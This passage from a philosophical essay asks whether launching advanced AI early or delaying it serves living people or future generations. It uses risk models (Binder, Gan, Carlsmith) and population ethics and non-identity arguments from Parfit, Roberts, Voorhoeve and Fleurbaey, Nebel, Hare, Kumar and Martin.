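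The online essay *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* gives a more extreme case. Someone aged 55 can launch advanced AI today with a 50% risk of extinction, or leave it to arrive in 70 years with a 1% risk. For selfish reasons, this person might launch it today, since they would otherwise die within 15 to 50 years. For future generations, that would be a terrible choice. A reader replied that people cannot predict much beyond 20 years, so for practical purposes we should ignore all future generations but one. That would greatly reduce the number of future people whose interests count. But the woman born in 2100 prefers the later launch whether or not anyone comes after her, and a single generation like hers is enough to create a conflict with the 55-year-old's interests.

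The difference between the two groups is gradual. A child born ten years from now would be 36 at a launch in 46 years, and would face illness and accidents without AI's help until then. People born later lose less by waiting, and those born after the launch lose almost nothing.

### Astronomical waste

A much older argument about delay seems at first to favor haste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a civilization that has spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10 trillion stars supported 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. That is his cautious estimate, and including computer simulations of minds would make it far larger. Someone who wanted as many good lives as possible might conclude that nothing matters more than speeding up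 technology.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date of settlement by decades at most. If a good future would last a billion years at a steady level, losing the first 10 million years would reduce its value by 1%. Increasing the chance of that future by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of 10 million years. By this reasoning, the 46-year delay in the example would sacrifice almost none of the future's value, while the extra 14 percentage points would be an enormous gain.

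This argument adds up the welfare of trillions of people, most of whom would exist only if the future went well. A contractualist, who compares complaints one person at a time, would not accept such a sum. The case for patience in Binder's model depends only on each later person's chance of living after a success, so it would be the same if the future population were eight billion.

Discounting can reverse the conclusion. A planner who values a success 1% less for each year it is delayed should add that 1% to the background risk, which cuts the best delay from 46 years to about two. At 3%, the planner should launch immediately. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually consider discounting inappropriate for moral goods. Discounting is also hard to defend on behalf of the woman born in 2100, because a launch in 2070 does not postpone anything in her life. A guardian who discounted her welfare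 would be giving it less weight only because she lives later.

The 2003 paper also considered a utilitarian who cares mainly about existing people and those who will come to exist. If living people had no hope of benefiting from advanced technology, they would lose an average of about 40 years of life each to extinction. Bostrom thought that preventing extinction would then be very important but would not outweigh everything else. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, they would also have a reason to want the technology soon, and the utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Häggström thought it was out of character for Bostrom to focus only on living people in his 2026 paper, but that paper works out in detail a calculation Bostrom had described in 2003.

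### Other dangers during the wait

People who favor speed can accept Binder's model and dispute the numbers. They might say that the world is more dangerous than 0.1% a year suggests, because of nuclear war or engineered pandemics. With the same AI risk as before, a higher background risk shortens the best delay considerably:

| Background risk per year | Chance of disaster in a century | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
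|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 60 years | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 46 years | 2% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 16 years | 9% |
| 1% | 63% | 4 years | 17% |
| 1.25% or more | at least 71% | none | 20% |

Carlsmith uses a risk of 0.1% a year for dangers other than AI, rounding up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6% over a century. Later people would want an immediate launch only if the true risk were more than twelve times Carlsmith's figure. The risk could rise, since AI that helps people design pathogens might spread faster than the defenses against them. But a danger counts against waiting only if successful AI would remove it, and Carlsmith expects that the years just after a success might still be quite dangerous.

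Humanity can also reduce *b* directly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that slowing AI could let risks from other technologies accumulate, but adds that reducing those risks would make it safer to delay AI. For example, better pandemic defenses would protect people during the wait and make a longer wait worthwhile.

### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Another argument for speed concerns *s*(*t*). If researchers can learn how to control advanced systems only by studying them, the risk may hardly fall until those systems exist, and waiting to build them would add background risk for no benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 for roughly this reason. He compares studying the models of that time to solve the alignment problems of later ones to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.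 But he thinks current models are very informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

Later people would then want developers to reach the informative stage reasonably quickly and wait there. Suppose the AI risk is 20% at that stage and halves every year. The best further delay is about seven years for later people and between two and three years for a living person facing 2.5% yearly mortality. Fast progress greatly narrows their disagreement over dates, but they still disagree over risk. The living person would launch at about 3.5%, while later people would wait until the risk fell to about 0.14%.

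When safety progress is slow, waiting can benefit later people but not the living person. If the AI risk is 20%, waiting is better for later people than an immediate launch as long as that risk falls by more than about 0.4% of its level each year. For the living person, it would have to fall by more than 10% of its level each year. Later people would have no reason to wait only if safety research achieved almost nothing.

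Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk from AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI company with limited computing power and focuses on this unknown. His numbers follow the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. In his scenario, developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% risk of losing control of it. The company could instead spend a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follow the original development path while still using spare capacity for safety. That would reduce the risk to 8%, even if safety research were only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. If it were less than about 57% as productive, no policy could keep the monthly risk under Gan's chosen ceiling without delaying development by more than a year.

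### What a bad pause can do

A real delay would have side effects, unlike the 46-year delay in the example. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Enforcing the pause might also require a control apparatus that pushes the world toward totalitarianism. Carlsmith worries most about measures that concentrate power, such as putting all AI development into a single international project. He also worries that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states.

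Some of these effects raise *b* during the pause, and others lower *s*(*t*) when it ends. In the example, a five-year delay without these effects raises later people's chance of success from 80% to 84%. If the pause also carried a one-off 5% risk of permanent disaster, for example by provoking a war, the gain would disappear. With a 46-year delay, the one-off risk could be as high as about 14% before the gain disappeared.

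Dangerous systems that are already in use make waiting riskier too. Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which continues during a pause, from the danger of building a stronger one, which a pause stops. In his scenario, a year's pause at the start adds a risk of about 1.8% from existing models, eighteen times Carlsmith's yearly background risk. The pause is still well worth it in the model, because Gan assumes that the safety research done that year cuts the total risk from 75% to 40%. At the end of the full-speed path, just running the strongest model would carry a risk of about 45% in a month, so it would be far too late to stop building and leave that model running.

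Progress in algorithms could also limit how long a pause holds. It has been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Carlsmith calculates that, at that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the computing power of a paused leader would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress, but secret research on algorithms is hard to detect. He thinks a large coalition of countries could probably prevent anyone from building the most dangerous systems for a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades.

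These problems make 46 years an unrealistic target, but they do much less to support launching at once, because the first ten years of waiting provide half of the total gain to later people.

### Guardians with something to gain

Suppose surgeons can perform a safer version of the girl's heart operation next year. Her father needs treatment this month, and the only one available uses tissue that would be removed during her operation. He might sincerely believe operating now is best for her, but a hospital would want someone else to decide. Living people who choose an early launch on behalf of later generations have a similar conflict of interest. At 2.5% yearly mortality, waiting 46 years would cut their own chance of seeing a success from 80% to 31%.

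People with a personal stake in AI progress can still favor slowing it down. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He also runs a company that profits from AI, yet he argues for slowing down, though he rejects a full stop. Carlsmith, who works at the same company but writes only for himself, thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years.

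Finding an independent guardian is harder here than in medicine. When research involves a ward of the state, a review board can appoint an advocate with no ties to the research. But everyone alive has a stake in when AI is launched, because they might die before a late launch. Healthy young people come closest to being independent, since they would lose little by waiting a few decades. A decision that gave extra weight to their interests would probably serve later people better than one based on the interests of the average living person.

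People who can comfortably wait may be biased toward delay. Bostrom points out that if those in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades. By then, a new group will have replaced them, with its own reasons for delay. Later people would also lose from endless postponement, because the background risk would keep accumulating.

Living people can ask for an early launch for their own sake, rather than as guardians of later people. A dying patient, for example, may have a strong complaint against delay. But she would be asking others to bear a greater risk so that she can live, and that needs a different defense from the claim that the risk is in their interest. In the worked example that claim is false, because launching at once lowers later people's chance of success by 14 percentage points.

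## Who exists after success, catastrophe or restraint

The case for waiting treated people born later as one group who would exist whenever AI arrived. The surgical comparison also assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. The girl is the same person whatever her parents decide and however the operation goes. But the decision to build AI would change who has children and when, and so would whether AI succeeded or ended in disaster. After a few generations, different people would exist in each outcome.

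### One example

Suppose that building AI has a 90% chance of success, an 8% chance of a survivable catastrophe and a 2% chance of extinction. Ten billion people would live after a success, ten billion after a survivable catastrophe and ten billion under restraint, with nobody in more than one group. Sofia is a typical member of the first group, Carl of the second and Rosa of the third.

| | Chance | Who lives | Value of each life |
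|---|---|---|---|
| Build: success | 90% | Sofia's group | 100 |
| Build: survivable catastrophe | 8% | Carl's group | 20 |
| Build: extinction | 2% | no one | none |
| Restraint | certain if chosen | Rosa's group | 50 |

These numbers are invented. Carl's life is much worse than the others but still worth living. The groups are the same size to separate the question of who exists from whether it is better for more people to exist. Parfit considered the second question the hardest in this area.

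If the same ten billion people would live in every outcome, building would give each of them an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 0 = 91.6, against 50 under restraint. A guardian acting for any of them could choose to build, and building would be better by the ex ante Pareto principle. But nobody in the example has a prospect worth 91.6. Sofia's life is worth 100 if she is born, Carl's is worth 20 if he is born, and neither is born under restraint. Anyone who says that building is in Sofia's or Carl's interest must first decide how to value the futures in which that person never exists.

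### Counting non-existence as zero

One answer is to give non-existence the same value as a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, which is zero on this scale. The prospects are then:

| | Sofia | Carl | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 90 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Restraint | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, call this the Prospects of Existence View. They eventually reject it, but first defend it against the objection that it makes no sense. According to this objection, if living is better for Sofia than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for her, which is absurd because she would not have been there for it to be worse for.

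The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that comparing a person's existence with her non-existence involves three things: the person, a state in which she lives and a state in which she does not. The two states are abstract possibilities, so both can be compared even though only one comes about, but the person must actually exist. If Sofia is born, we can say that her life is better for her than never existing. If she is never born, the comparison lacks a person, and it does not follow that anything was worse for her.

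Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey add that most of us already make such comparisons about terrible lives. If a child would suffer without relief from birth to death, we think it better for the child's own sake not to create her. It would be strange to accept this but deny that creating a child who would have a good life can be better for her own sake.

Even with the zeros, the defender of the gamble cannot rely on the surgical comparison. Building is better for Sofia and Carl but worse for Rosa, who loses a prospect worth 50, so ex ante Pareto does not apply. Adding up the columns still gives 91.6 for building and 50 for restraint, but that now means weighing Sofia's gain against Rosa's loss, and the girl's parents never had to weigh one child against another.

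Carl's score is even harder to accept. Because he is never born under restraint, he counts as a beneficiary of the gamble, although he lives only if it ends in catastrophe. His expected benefit also rises with the probability of catastrophe. If a company removed its safeguards and raised that probability from 8% to 80%, making success correspondingly less likely, his prospect would improve from 1.6 to 16.

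Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey reject the view because of a different case. Either Jane or Kathy will exist, and we can set the odds. Kathy's life would be worth 70 and Jane's slightly more. It seems obvious that we should make sure Jane is the one who exists. But suppose we count non-existence as zero and also give priority to whoever has the worse prospects, as they think we should in ordinary cases. Kathy's prospects are then terrible if Jane is certain to exist, so we ought to give the two of them roughly equal chances. That would be right if Kathy were going to live anyway and the zero stood for a miserable life. But if she never exists, we have treated no one badly. By the same reasoning, no one loses Rosa's 50 if we build, or Sofia's 90 if we don't.

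### Refusing to compare

Instead of filling the blanks with zeros, we could leave them empty. But an expected value needs a figure for every possible outcome, and if we build, Carl has one only for the catastrophe and none for the other 92%. *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears 2023) cites the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson for the conclusion that contingent people have no well-defined expectations.

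They show that some judgments about prospects survive. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann exists. On heads she has a life worth 1 whatever we do, and on tails she is never born. Bob exists either way, and we can choose between two options for him:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: Ann | 1 | not born |
| Option A: Bob | 1 | 7 |
| Option B: Ann | 1 | not born |
| Option B: Bob | 9 | 1 |

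Under both options, Bob has an even chance of a life worth 1. Otherwise, his life is worth 9 under option B and only 7 under option A. Ann's situation is the same under both. So B is better for the only person the choice affects, and we can say so without calculating Ann's expected well-being. Gustafsson and Spears use the case against a version of utilitarianism that ranks options by their expected average well-being. This view ranks A higher, since its expected average is 4 and B's is 3.

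Their principle applies only when everyone affected exists whatever happens. The choice between building AI and restraint doesn't meet this condition, because it determines whether Sofia, Carl and Rosa live at all. If we accept the blanks, none of them has an ex ante interest in either option.

This avoids counting Carl as a beneficiary of the catastrophe. It also defeats premise 4 of the argument for the gamble, since the girl had an interest in her operation and later people have none in AI. But we could then no longer say that an 80% chance of catastrophe is worse for later people than an 8% chance. The case for waiting would also be weaker, because a launch today and a launch in 2070 would lead to different people being born in 2100, so no one born that year would be better off with the later launch. And if the catastrophe made Carl's life worse than no life at all, we could not give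 his interests as a reason to avoid creating him, which is hard to believe.

A compromise is to ask only how well off people would be if they existed. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey call this measure expected well-being conditional on existence, and it needs no figure for outcomes in which a person doesn't exist. In the example it is 100 for Sofia, 20 for Carl and 50 for Rosa. These figures are hard to combine. If we average them over everyone who might live, building scores (100 + 20) / 2 = 60 and restraint scores 50. Building would still score 60 if success had a 1% chance and catastrophe 97%, because the average doesn't reflect how likely each group is to exist. Gustafsson and Spears show that this kind of averaging can even favor an option that has lower average well-being than its rival whatever happens. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey avoid the problem by valuing each outcome first and then weighting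 that value by the outcome's probability.

### An equal chance for everyone who might exist

So far we have assumed that Sofia could live only after success and Carl only after a catastrophe. That may be true, but nobody today could know it. A method based on the work of the philosopher Melinda Roberts starts from this lack of knowledge.

Roberts (2007), in *The Non-identity Fallacy*, discusses a woman who runs a lottery and steals some of the prize money just before she draws the winning number. The theft takes 20.73 seconds, and this timing affects how the balls fall, so that William wins what is left of the prize. Without the theft, he would almost certainly have won nothing. The question is whether the theft therefore did him no harm.

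Roberts thinks the theft harmed William. The argument that it did not relies on comparing what we learned afterwards about the theft, including its exact length, with what anyone could have predicted about an honest draw. Just before the theft, William's chance of winning was tiny with or without it, but the prize was bigger in an honest draw, so the theft made his ticket worth less.

Roberts treats the non-identity problem in the same way. One of her examples, from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, is a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. Roberts answers the argument that this child would never have existed without the contract by pointing out that the couple could have pretended to sign, just as quickly, and gone on to the same hotel. Beforehand, that would have given the child as good a chance of existing as a real signature did, and a much better life.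 In her encyclopedia entry, Roberts calls the probabilities of existence a "wash", because they are tiny whatever the parents do.

To apply this to AI, let *e* be the chance that a given possible person exists in an outcome that has a population. If we know nothing that connects particular people with particular outcomes, *e* is the same after success, after a survivable catastrophe and under restraint. Following the 2007 article, we count never existing as zero. Building then gives each possible person

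0.9 × 100*e* + 0.08 × 20*e* = 91.6*e*,

and restraint gives 50*e*. Sofia, Carl and Rosa all have better prospects if we build.

Of the three methods, this one helps the defender of the gamble most. It restores the unanimity that ex ante Pareto requires and relies only on what a decision-maker could know. It also avoids the absurd result about safeguards. If the chance of catastrophe rose to 80% and the chance of success fell to 18%, everyone's prospect from building would drop to 34*e*, and everyone would prefer restraint.

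But someone who uses equal chances to defend the gamble must also accept them as an argument for waiting if waiting would improve the odds. Roberts asks how well off a person could have been under any available alternative, not only how well off they would have been if the agents had not acted. Suppose a later launch would have a 96% chance of success, a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction. It would be worth 96.6*e* to each possible person, so launching now would be against the interests of all of them.

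The benefit to each person is also tiny. Even if *e* were as high as one in a trillion, building would improve each possible person's prospects by only 42 trillionths of a point, on a scale where success is worth 100. Roberts faces the same difficulty with harm, and leaves open whether to measure it by the tiny difference in expected well-being or by the much larger difference between the life a person has and the one they could have had. The larger measure would not help the defender in the case of Carl, who has a life worth 20 and could have had one worth 50 under restraint, though this was extremely unlikely.

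The tiny benefits become large again only if we add them up. If *e* is one in a trillion, ten billion actual people require ten billion trillion possible people, nearly all of whom will never live whatever anyone decides. Their combined gain equals the increase in total well-being from raising the average for ten billion people from 50 to 91.6. The sum is correct, but it is doubtful whether we can learn anything from it about fairness to individuals that we could not learn from the total. Roberts, however, uses the probabilities to identify harm to people who do come to exist, and excludes those who never do.

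Counting all possible people in this way also favors large populations. If a survivable catastrophe left a hundred billion people with lives worth 20, each possible person would be ten times as likely to exist as after a success with ten billion people. The catastrophe would then be worth 200*e*, making it better for everyone than the success. This resembles Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than many excellent ones.

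Gustafsson and Spears would have a more basic objection, because the method still counts never existing as zero. Never existing is by far the most likely result of any choice for Carl, and it may have no value for him at all, not even the zero assumed in 91.6*e*. We could avoid the zero by asking what he can expect if he exists. For someone equally likely to belong to any group, the answer is 91.6 / 0.98, or about 93.5, if we build and 50 if we do not. That comparison seems cleaner, but it leaves out extinction.

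### Extinction without future victims

Suppose the chance of extinction were 50% instead of 2%, with success and survivable catastrophe sharing the rest in the same ratio as before. If non-existence counts as zero, building is worth 46.7*e* to each possible person, which is less than restraint. If we consider only how people can expect to fare if they exist, building is still worth 93.5. The higher risk of extinction doesn't change that figure because extinction leaves nobody who fares badly.

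A person-affecting view treats the missing people similarly. In *What We Owe to Future People* (2015), Finneron-Burns applies Scanlon's contractualism to later generations and writes that extinction might be bad but could not be an injustice, since there would be nobody to whom it was unjust. She distinguishes future people who will exist from those who are merely possible. According to Roberts, Finneron-Burns holds that we owe justification only to people who will exist at some time. If AI ends humanity, Sofia, Carl and Rosa will never exist, so on this view we owe them no justification.

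Extinction would still harm living people. Perhaps eight billion would die, including the three-year-old boy, and some would first lose their children or live their last months in fear. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of these losses, and they are enough to make a reckless launch wrong. But because they fall on people already alive, they don't help settle what is fair to people born later.

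Parfit imagined a case without such losses. We discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method makes us unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and after we die there are no more people. On a person-affecting view, nothing has gone wrong. Parfit thought this view was deeply mistaken. Our successors could prevent most human suffering and might achieve a great deal over the next million or billion years, here and elsewhere in the galaxy, so it would probably be very much worse if they never lived. He admitted that the person-affecting view is not obviously false, since we may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one.

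The disagreement has odd consequences for AI policy. Suppose engineers could change a system so that any failure that would have caused a survivable catastrophe caused extinction instead. The chance of success would stay at 90%, and the chance of extinction would rise from 2% to 10%. Someone who cared only about later people with bad lives would have to welcome the change, because no such people would exist. Someone who thinks that lost future lives matter would reject it, since lives worth 20 are better than no lives. Most of us would reject it too, though perhaps mainly because of the people alive at the time, and that reason would disappear if the extinction were painless, as in Parfit's example.

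Saying how much the lost lives matter requires a theory that can compare populations of different sizes. In his early work, Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome with the lower quality of life is worse. This principle, which he still discussed in 2017, ranks success above restraint, and restraint above a survivable catastrophe, without requiring that anyone be worse off. But it does not apply to extinction, because the numbers differ. Adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives would cover extinction, but it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

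In the example, the total is also higher under the gamble, at 916 billion (ten billion lives at an average of 91.6) against 500 billion under restraint. Appealing to the total is no longer an argument from the interests of the people affected, though a defender of AI may find it the most natural argument to make. The total is higher because Sofia's group would probably replace Rosa's. The girl's parents do not justify her operation by saying that, if all goes well, a different and healthier child will take her place.

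### Winners and losers who never meet

If the girl's operation goes badly, her parents can say that the odds were good for her, but after a survivable catastrophe the builders of AI cannot say this to Carl. There was a 90% chance of a good future, but he would almost certainly not have existed in it. On Roberts's method, his chance of being born into that future was 0.9*e*, which is close to zero.

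Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think this difference matters morally. In their central case, either Ann or Bob will exist, with equal probability, and we must choose between two ways to help. One gives whoever exists a life worth 60. The other gives Ann a life worth 40 if she exists, or Bob a life worth 80 if he does. They suggest imagining a future generation whose membership depends on how much the planet warms. Ann's group would exist after three degrees of warming and Bob's after two. If both futures belonged to one person, the options would be equally good for her and we could choose either. Because the futures "belong to different people", they think we ought to choose 60 for whoever exists, since improving Ann's life from 40 to 60 matters more than improving Bob's from 60 to 80.

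Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, agrees about cases like this one. Ann's expected interests could justify a risky option to her only if the good future might have been hers. If it would have been Bob's, choosing the risky option seems to sacrifice her for him.

How much the separation matters depends on the odds. Leaving extinction aside, suppose that building leads either to success or to a survivable catastrophe. A guardian choosing for one person would build if the chance of success were above 37.5%, the point at which the expected value reaches 50. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey value each outcome by how people fare in it plus a bonus for how good their prospects were, and the bonus grows more slowly as prospects improve. They do not give a formula, but Nebel uses the square root of conditional expected well-being as an illustration. With that bonus and separate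 populations, the chance of success must be at least 38.1%. A stronger priority for people with poor prospects would raise the threshold, but it would have to be very strong to rule out building at odds of 90 to 8. For a gamble as favorable as the one in the example, the separation affects the verdict less than it affects what the builders can truthfully say to Carl.

Sofia and Carl never exist together, so Sofia's group cannot compensate Carl's, and any transfer between them must happen before the result is known. Suppose that planners could bury seeds, medicines and technical manuals without changing who is born later. The cost would lower the value of each life after a success from 100 to 99, and the supplies would raise the value of each life after a survivable catastrophe from 20 to 31. For a single person facing the gamble, this would slightly reduce the expected value, from 91.6 to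 91.58. But Carl would be far worse off than Sofia, so someone who gives even modest priority to the worse off should bury the supplies. Nebel would reach the same conclusion, since he holds that a person's complaint about missing out on a benefit is stronger the worse off that person is.

Nebel nevertheless doubts that good prospects are valuable in themselves. In his example, a doctor's patient has a 55% chance of having a rare condition. If the doctor does nothing, the patient will have one child, with a life worth 1, if she has the condition, and a different child, with a life worth 81, if she does not. The doctor could instead make sure that the same child is born either way, but that child's life would be worth 0 if the patient has the condition and 80 if she does not. With the square-root bonus, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's theory favors intervening, by 42 to 41.6, because the child would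 then have had a chance of the good life. Nebel thinks the doctor should obviously do nothing, because that leads to a better life whether or not the patient has the condition.

An AI version of the doctor's choice could arise if a government stored embryos so that the same people would be born after a success and after a survivable catastrophe. Each of them could then gain or lose from the gamble, as a patient can from surgery. If it is a serious moral problem that the winners and losers would otherwise be different people, the scheme should be worth at least a small sacrifice in everyone's well-being, but it is hard to see whom the sacrifice would help. Nebel compares unrealized chances to lottery tickets that someone buys for you without your knowledge, which don't make your life any better if they never win.

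*Equality for Prospective People* (Voorhoeve 2021) again defends conditional expected well-being. In a talk at the Australian National University, Voorhoeve replied to Nebel and another critic, Toby Handfield, that the quality of people's prospects when we decide to create them is an essential part of justifying the decision to them. Similarly, a surgeon whose operation has failed can tell the patient that the good odds were a reason to operate for the patient's sake, without claiming that the odds made the patient's life better. Carl could not be given that reason, even if he might have gained little from it.

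Nebel's own theory would still permit the gamble in the main example. He holds that people can complain about a choice only if they would have fared better under another, and neither Sofia nor Carl would have existed under restraint. With no such complaints on either side, we should choose the impartially better option, which on these numbers is to build. This leaves open whether Carl might have some other kind of complaint, or might waive it, but Nebel's theory gives no reason to build for Carl's sake.

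Some people would be partly in the girl's position and partly in Carl's. Suppose a company commits to building AI and finds out 20 years later whether it has succeeded. A boy conceived in the tenth year would be about nine when the result arrived. He would exist whether the outcome was success or catastrophe, and he would have a 90% chance of the better one. But he would not have been born under restraint, so the company could not tell him that the gamble gave him a better life than he would otherwise have had. It could still make his prospects better or worse in the ordinary sense. If it skipped a safety test when he was five and the system failed as a result, it would have harmed him just as Parfit's lazy technician harmed the people living near the tank.

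## Speaking of future people by description

Defenders of AI rarely have a particular future person in mind. They say that people in 2150 will be healthier or richer than we are, and this can be true whoever those people are. In the running example, Sofia would live only after a success, Carl only after a survivable catastrophe and Rosa only under restraint, so none of them could gain from the gamble the way the girl gains from her operation. But if "the people of 2150" can be the beneficiary, it may not matter that the phrase refers to different people in each outcome.

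### Better for whoever fills the role

If Clare waits two months before conceiving, her first child will live to eighty instead of forty. No child gains forty years, because the two possible children are different people, but waiting is in one sense better for her first child. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, applies a distinction from the philosophy of language to such cases. Waiting is better for Clare's first child *de dicto*, meaning better for whoever fits the description "Clare's first child". It is not better for her first child *de re*, which would require some particular child to be better off.

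Hare arrives at this proposal by rejecting moral actualism, the view that only an act's effects on actual people, including those who will exist later, determine whether it is right. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will suffer constantly and have a life worse than nothing. If they conceive, the child is actual and her suffering makes their act wrong. If they do not, there is no actual child for whom conceiving would have been worse, so conceiving would have been permissible. Whether conceiving is wrong then depends on whether they do it, so they cannot use actualism to decide. Applied to AI, actualism would count only the interests of Sofia's group after a success and only those of Rosa's group under restraint, so each choice could look right once we had made it.

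Role-based benefits also have limits. Parents who secretly exchanged their sick newborn for a healthy one would make things better for "their child" de dicto, but this would be a terrible thing to do because they owe their care to the baby they have. Clare abandons nobody by waiting, since neither child exists yet. A decision about people born in the next century is like hers in this respect.

But the comparison also exposes a gap in premise 4, which says that future people stand to the gamble as the child stands to the surgery. The girl's parents choose the operation for her, not for whoever happens to be their daughter. To use Hare's idea, a defender of the gamble must show that we can owe to a role something like what parents owe to a particular child. Hare's own view is weaker. He thinks we can have obligations concerning "my future child" in the de dicto sense, but not that breaking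 one wrongs the child who is actually born.

### Risk and general descriptions

In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) defends the stronger claim that a reckless policy can wrong people who would not have existed without it. His main example is Parfit's Risky Policy.

Kumar points out that someone can wrong you without harming you. If a driver speeds past while you are teaching your child to ride a bicycle, he wrongs you both by putting you at risk, even though neither of you is harmed. Kumar must then explain how a policy can put people at risk if they owe their existence to it, and answers that we never assess risk by reference to everything that makes a person the individual she is. To estimate a man's chance of going bald before fifty, we find out what proportion of men of his age, ethnicity and social background go bald by then. A description that included every other fact about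 him might settle whether he will, but nobody could use it.

Kumar gives the example of a couple who learn that they should take a drug for at least six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child may have a mutation linked to severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Kumar argues that, on the evidence they had, they still put her at risk and were lucky that her genes turned out to be normal. If they had followed the advice, they would presumably have had a different child, but that does not affect his point. In the same way, we can say today that burying waste in a certain place puts people in the further future at risk, without knowing who they will be.

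Kumar combines this account of risk with contractualism, which tests principles from standpoints. A standpoint is a general description of a person's situation and interests that many individuals could fit. It includes the reasons people in that situation typically have, such as wanting to avoid injury or to have time with friends. Contractualists rely on such descriptions because nobody could learn the actual preferences of everyone an action might affect. An action that violates a principle protecting a standpoint wrongs the particular people who fit it, whoever they are. Kumar leaves any interest in existing out of the description. The victims of the Risky Policy may be glad to be alive, but the community cannot count their existence as something it gave them in exchange for the risk.

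He wants to show that the victims are wronged, not just that the policy is bad, because people tend to put duties to one another ahead of impersonal concerns. If protecting the climate were only an impersonal concern, someone might argue that the jobs of people alive now should come first.

Kumar's view does not automatically rule out the gamble on AI. Like other ex ante contractualists, he discounts the objection from each standpoint by how likely the burden is, then compares it with the objections to the alternatives. The Risky Policy fails because it endangers later people so that the community and its immediate descendants can live slightly better. Success with AI, by contrast, would also benefit the people who bear most of the risk. In the example, they would very probably live much better than under restraint.

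On his view, launching early for the sake of living people is harder to defend, because it would be permissible only if their complaint about delay were stronger than the complaint of the later people who would bear the extra risk.

### Whose complaint is it?

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon left the non-identity problem open. He later suggested that people living in very bad conditions might, because of their position, object to the policy that caused those conditions, even if they owe their existence to it. But he said he had no worked-out view. Martin (2024) argues in *Navigating Nonidentity* that Kumar's attempt to develop one fails.

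On one of the two interpretations Martin considers, the complaint belongs to the type "future person" itself, but we cannot owe anything to a type. Kumar compares moral principles to laws, which specify what employers and employees owe each other without naming anyone. Martin replies that if a particular employee's reasons turn out to be very different from the typical employee's, morality should reflect her own reasons.

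On the other interpretation, the complaint belongs to a particular person, who objects because of how people of her type fare. This conflicts with Scanlon's requirement that people object on their own behalf. Within contractualism, you may object to a theme park in the Grand Canyon because you would lose the chance to enjoy the landscape, but not on behalf of the canyon. Carl would have a similar problem if he complained that the people of 2150 could have been better off, because he could not have been one of those better-off people.

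Martin illustrates this with a choice between two treatment programs for a painful disease, A and B. A works better but costs much more. Each suits only patients with certain medical characteristics, and no patient could receive both. "The future patient" is worse off if we choose B. But a woman whom only B can help has a strong reason to want B, and a description that hides this fact misrepresents her. Martin concludes that a standpoint must be narrow enough to match the reasons of the people it represents. Otherwise, we could define standpoints to produce whatever verdict we wanted.

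But suppose nobody knows which patients are suitable for which treatment. A sick woman then has a reason of her own to care that A works better, because she might be the one to receive it. Kumar could say that future people are in her position. Martin denies this because the woman already exists, and we just don't know which program she will be in. There is no existing person who, for all we know, might live either in a world that has conserved its resources or in one that has depleted them.

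Roberts's method, which gives each possible person a tiny chance of being born in either world, suggests a reply. But Martin's patient is a real person waiting for treatment, unlike a merely possible person. This objection is weaker for people conceived between the decision to build AI and its result. The general description "person living when the result arrives" matches their own reasons for wanting a safer system, but not any reason they might have for preferring restraint.

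Kumar also has a reply that does not depend on how many worlds a person could have lived in. In his view, anyone facing death at forty has a reason to object to it, whether or not she could have lived longer. We make comparisons only afterwards, when we ask whether some other principle would burden anyone as much. Martin treats such non-comparative objections as a separate view and considers it worth exploring. If it works, it can explain why a catastrophe would wrong Carl. It gives less support to the claim that success benefits Sofia, because a defender of the gamble wants to say that her life is better than what restraint would have brought.

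### When a new name changes the answer

Descriptions cause trouble for ex ante Pareto even when everyone affected is already alive. In *The ex ante pareto principle*, Mahtani (2017) argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to her. This puzzle is related to one from the logician Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks had one name for a bright object they saw in the evening sky and another for one they saw in the morning. Both were the planet Venus, but someone who didn't know this could believe something about one and not about the other.

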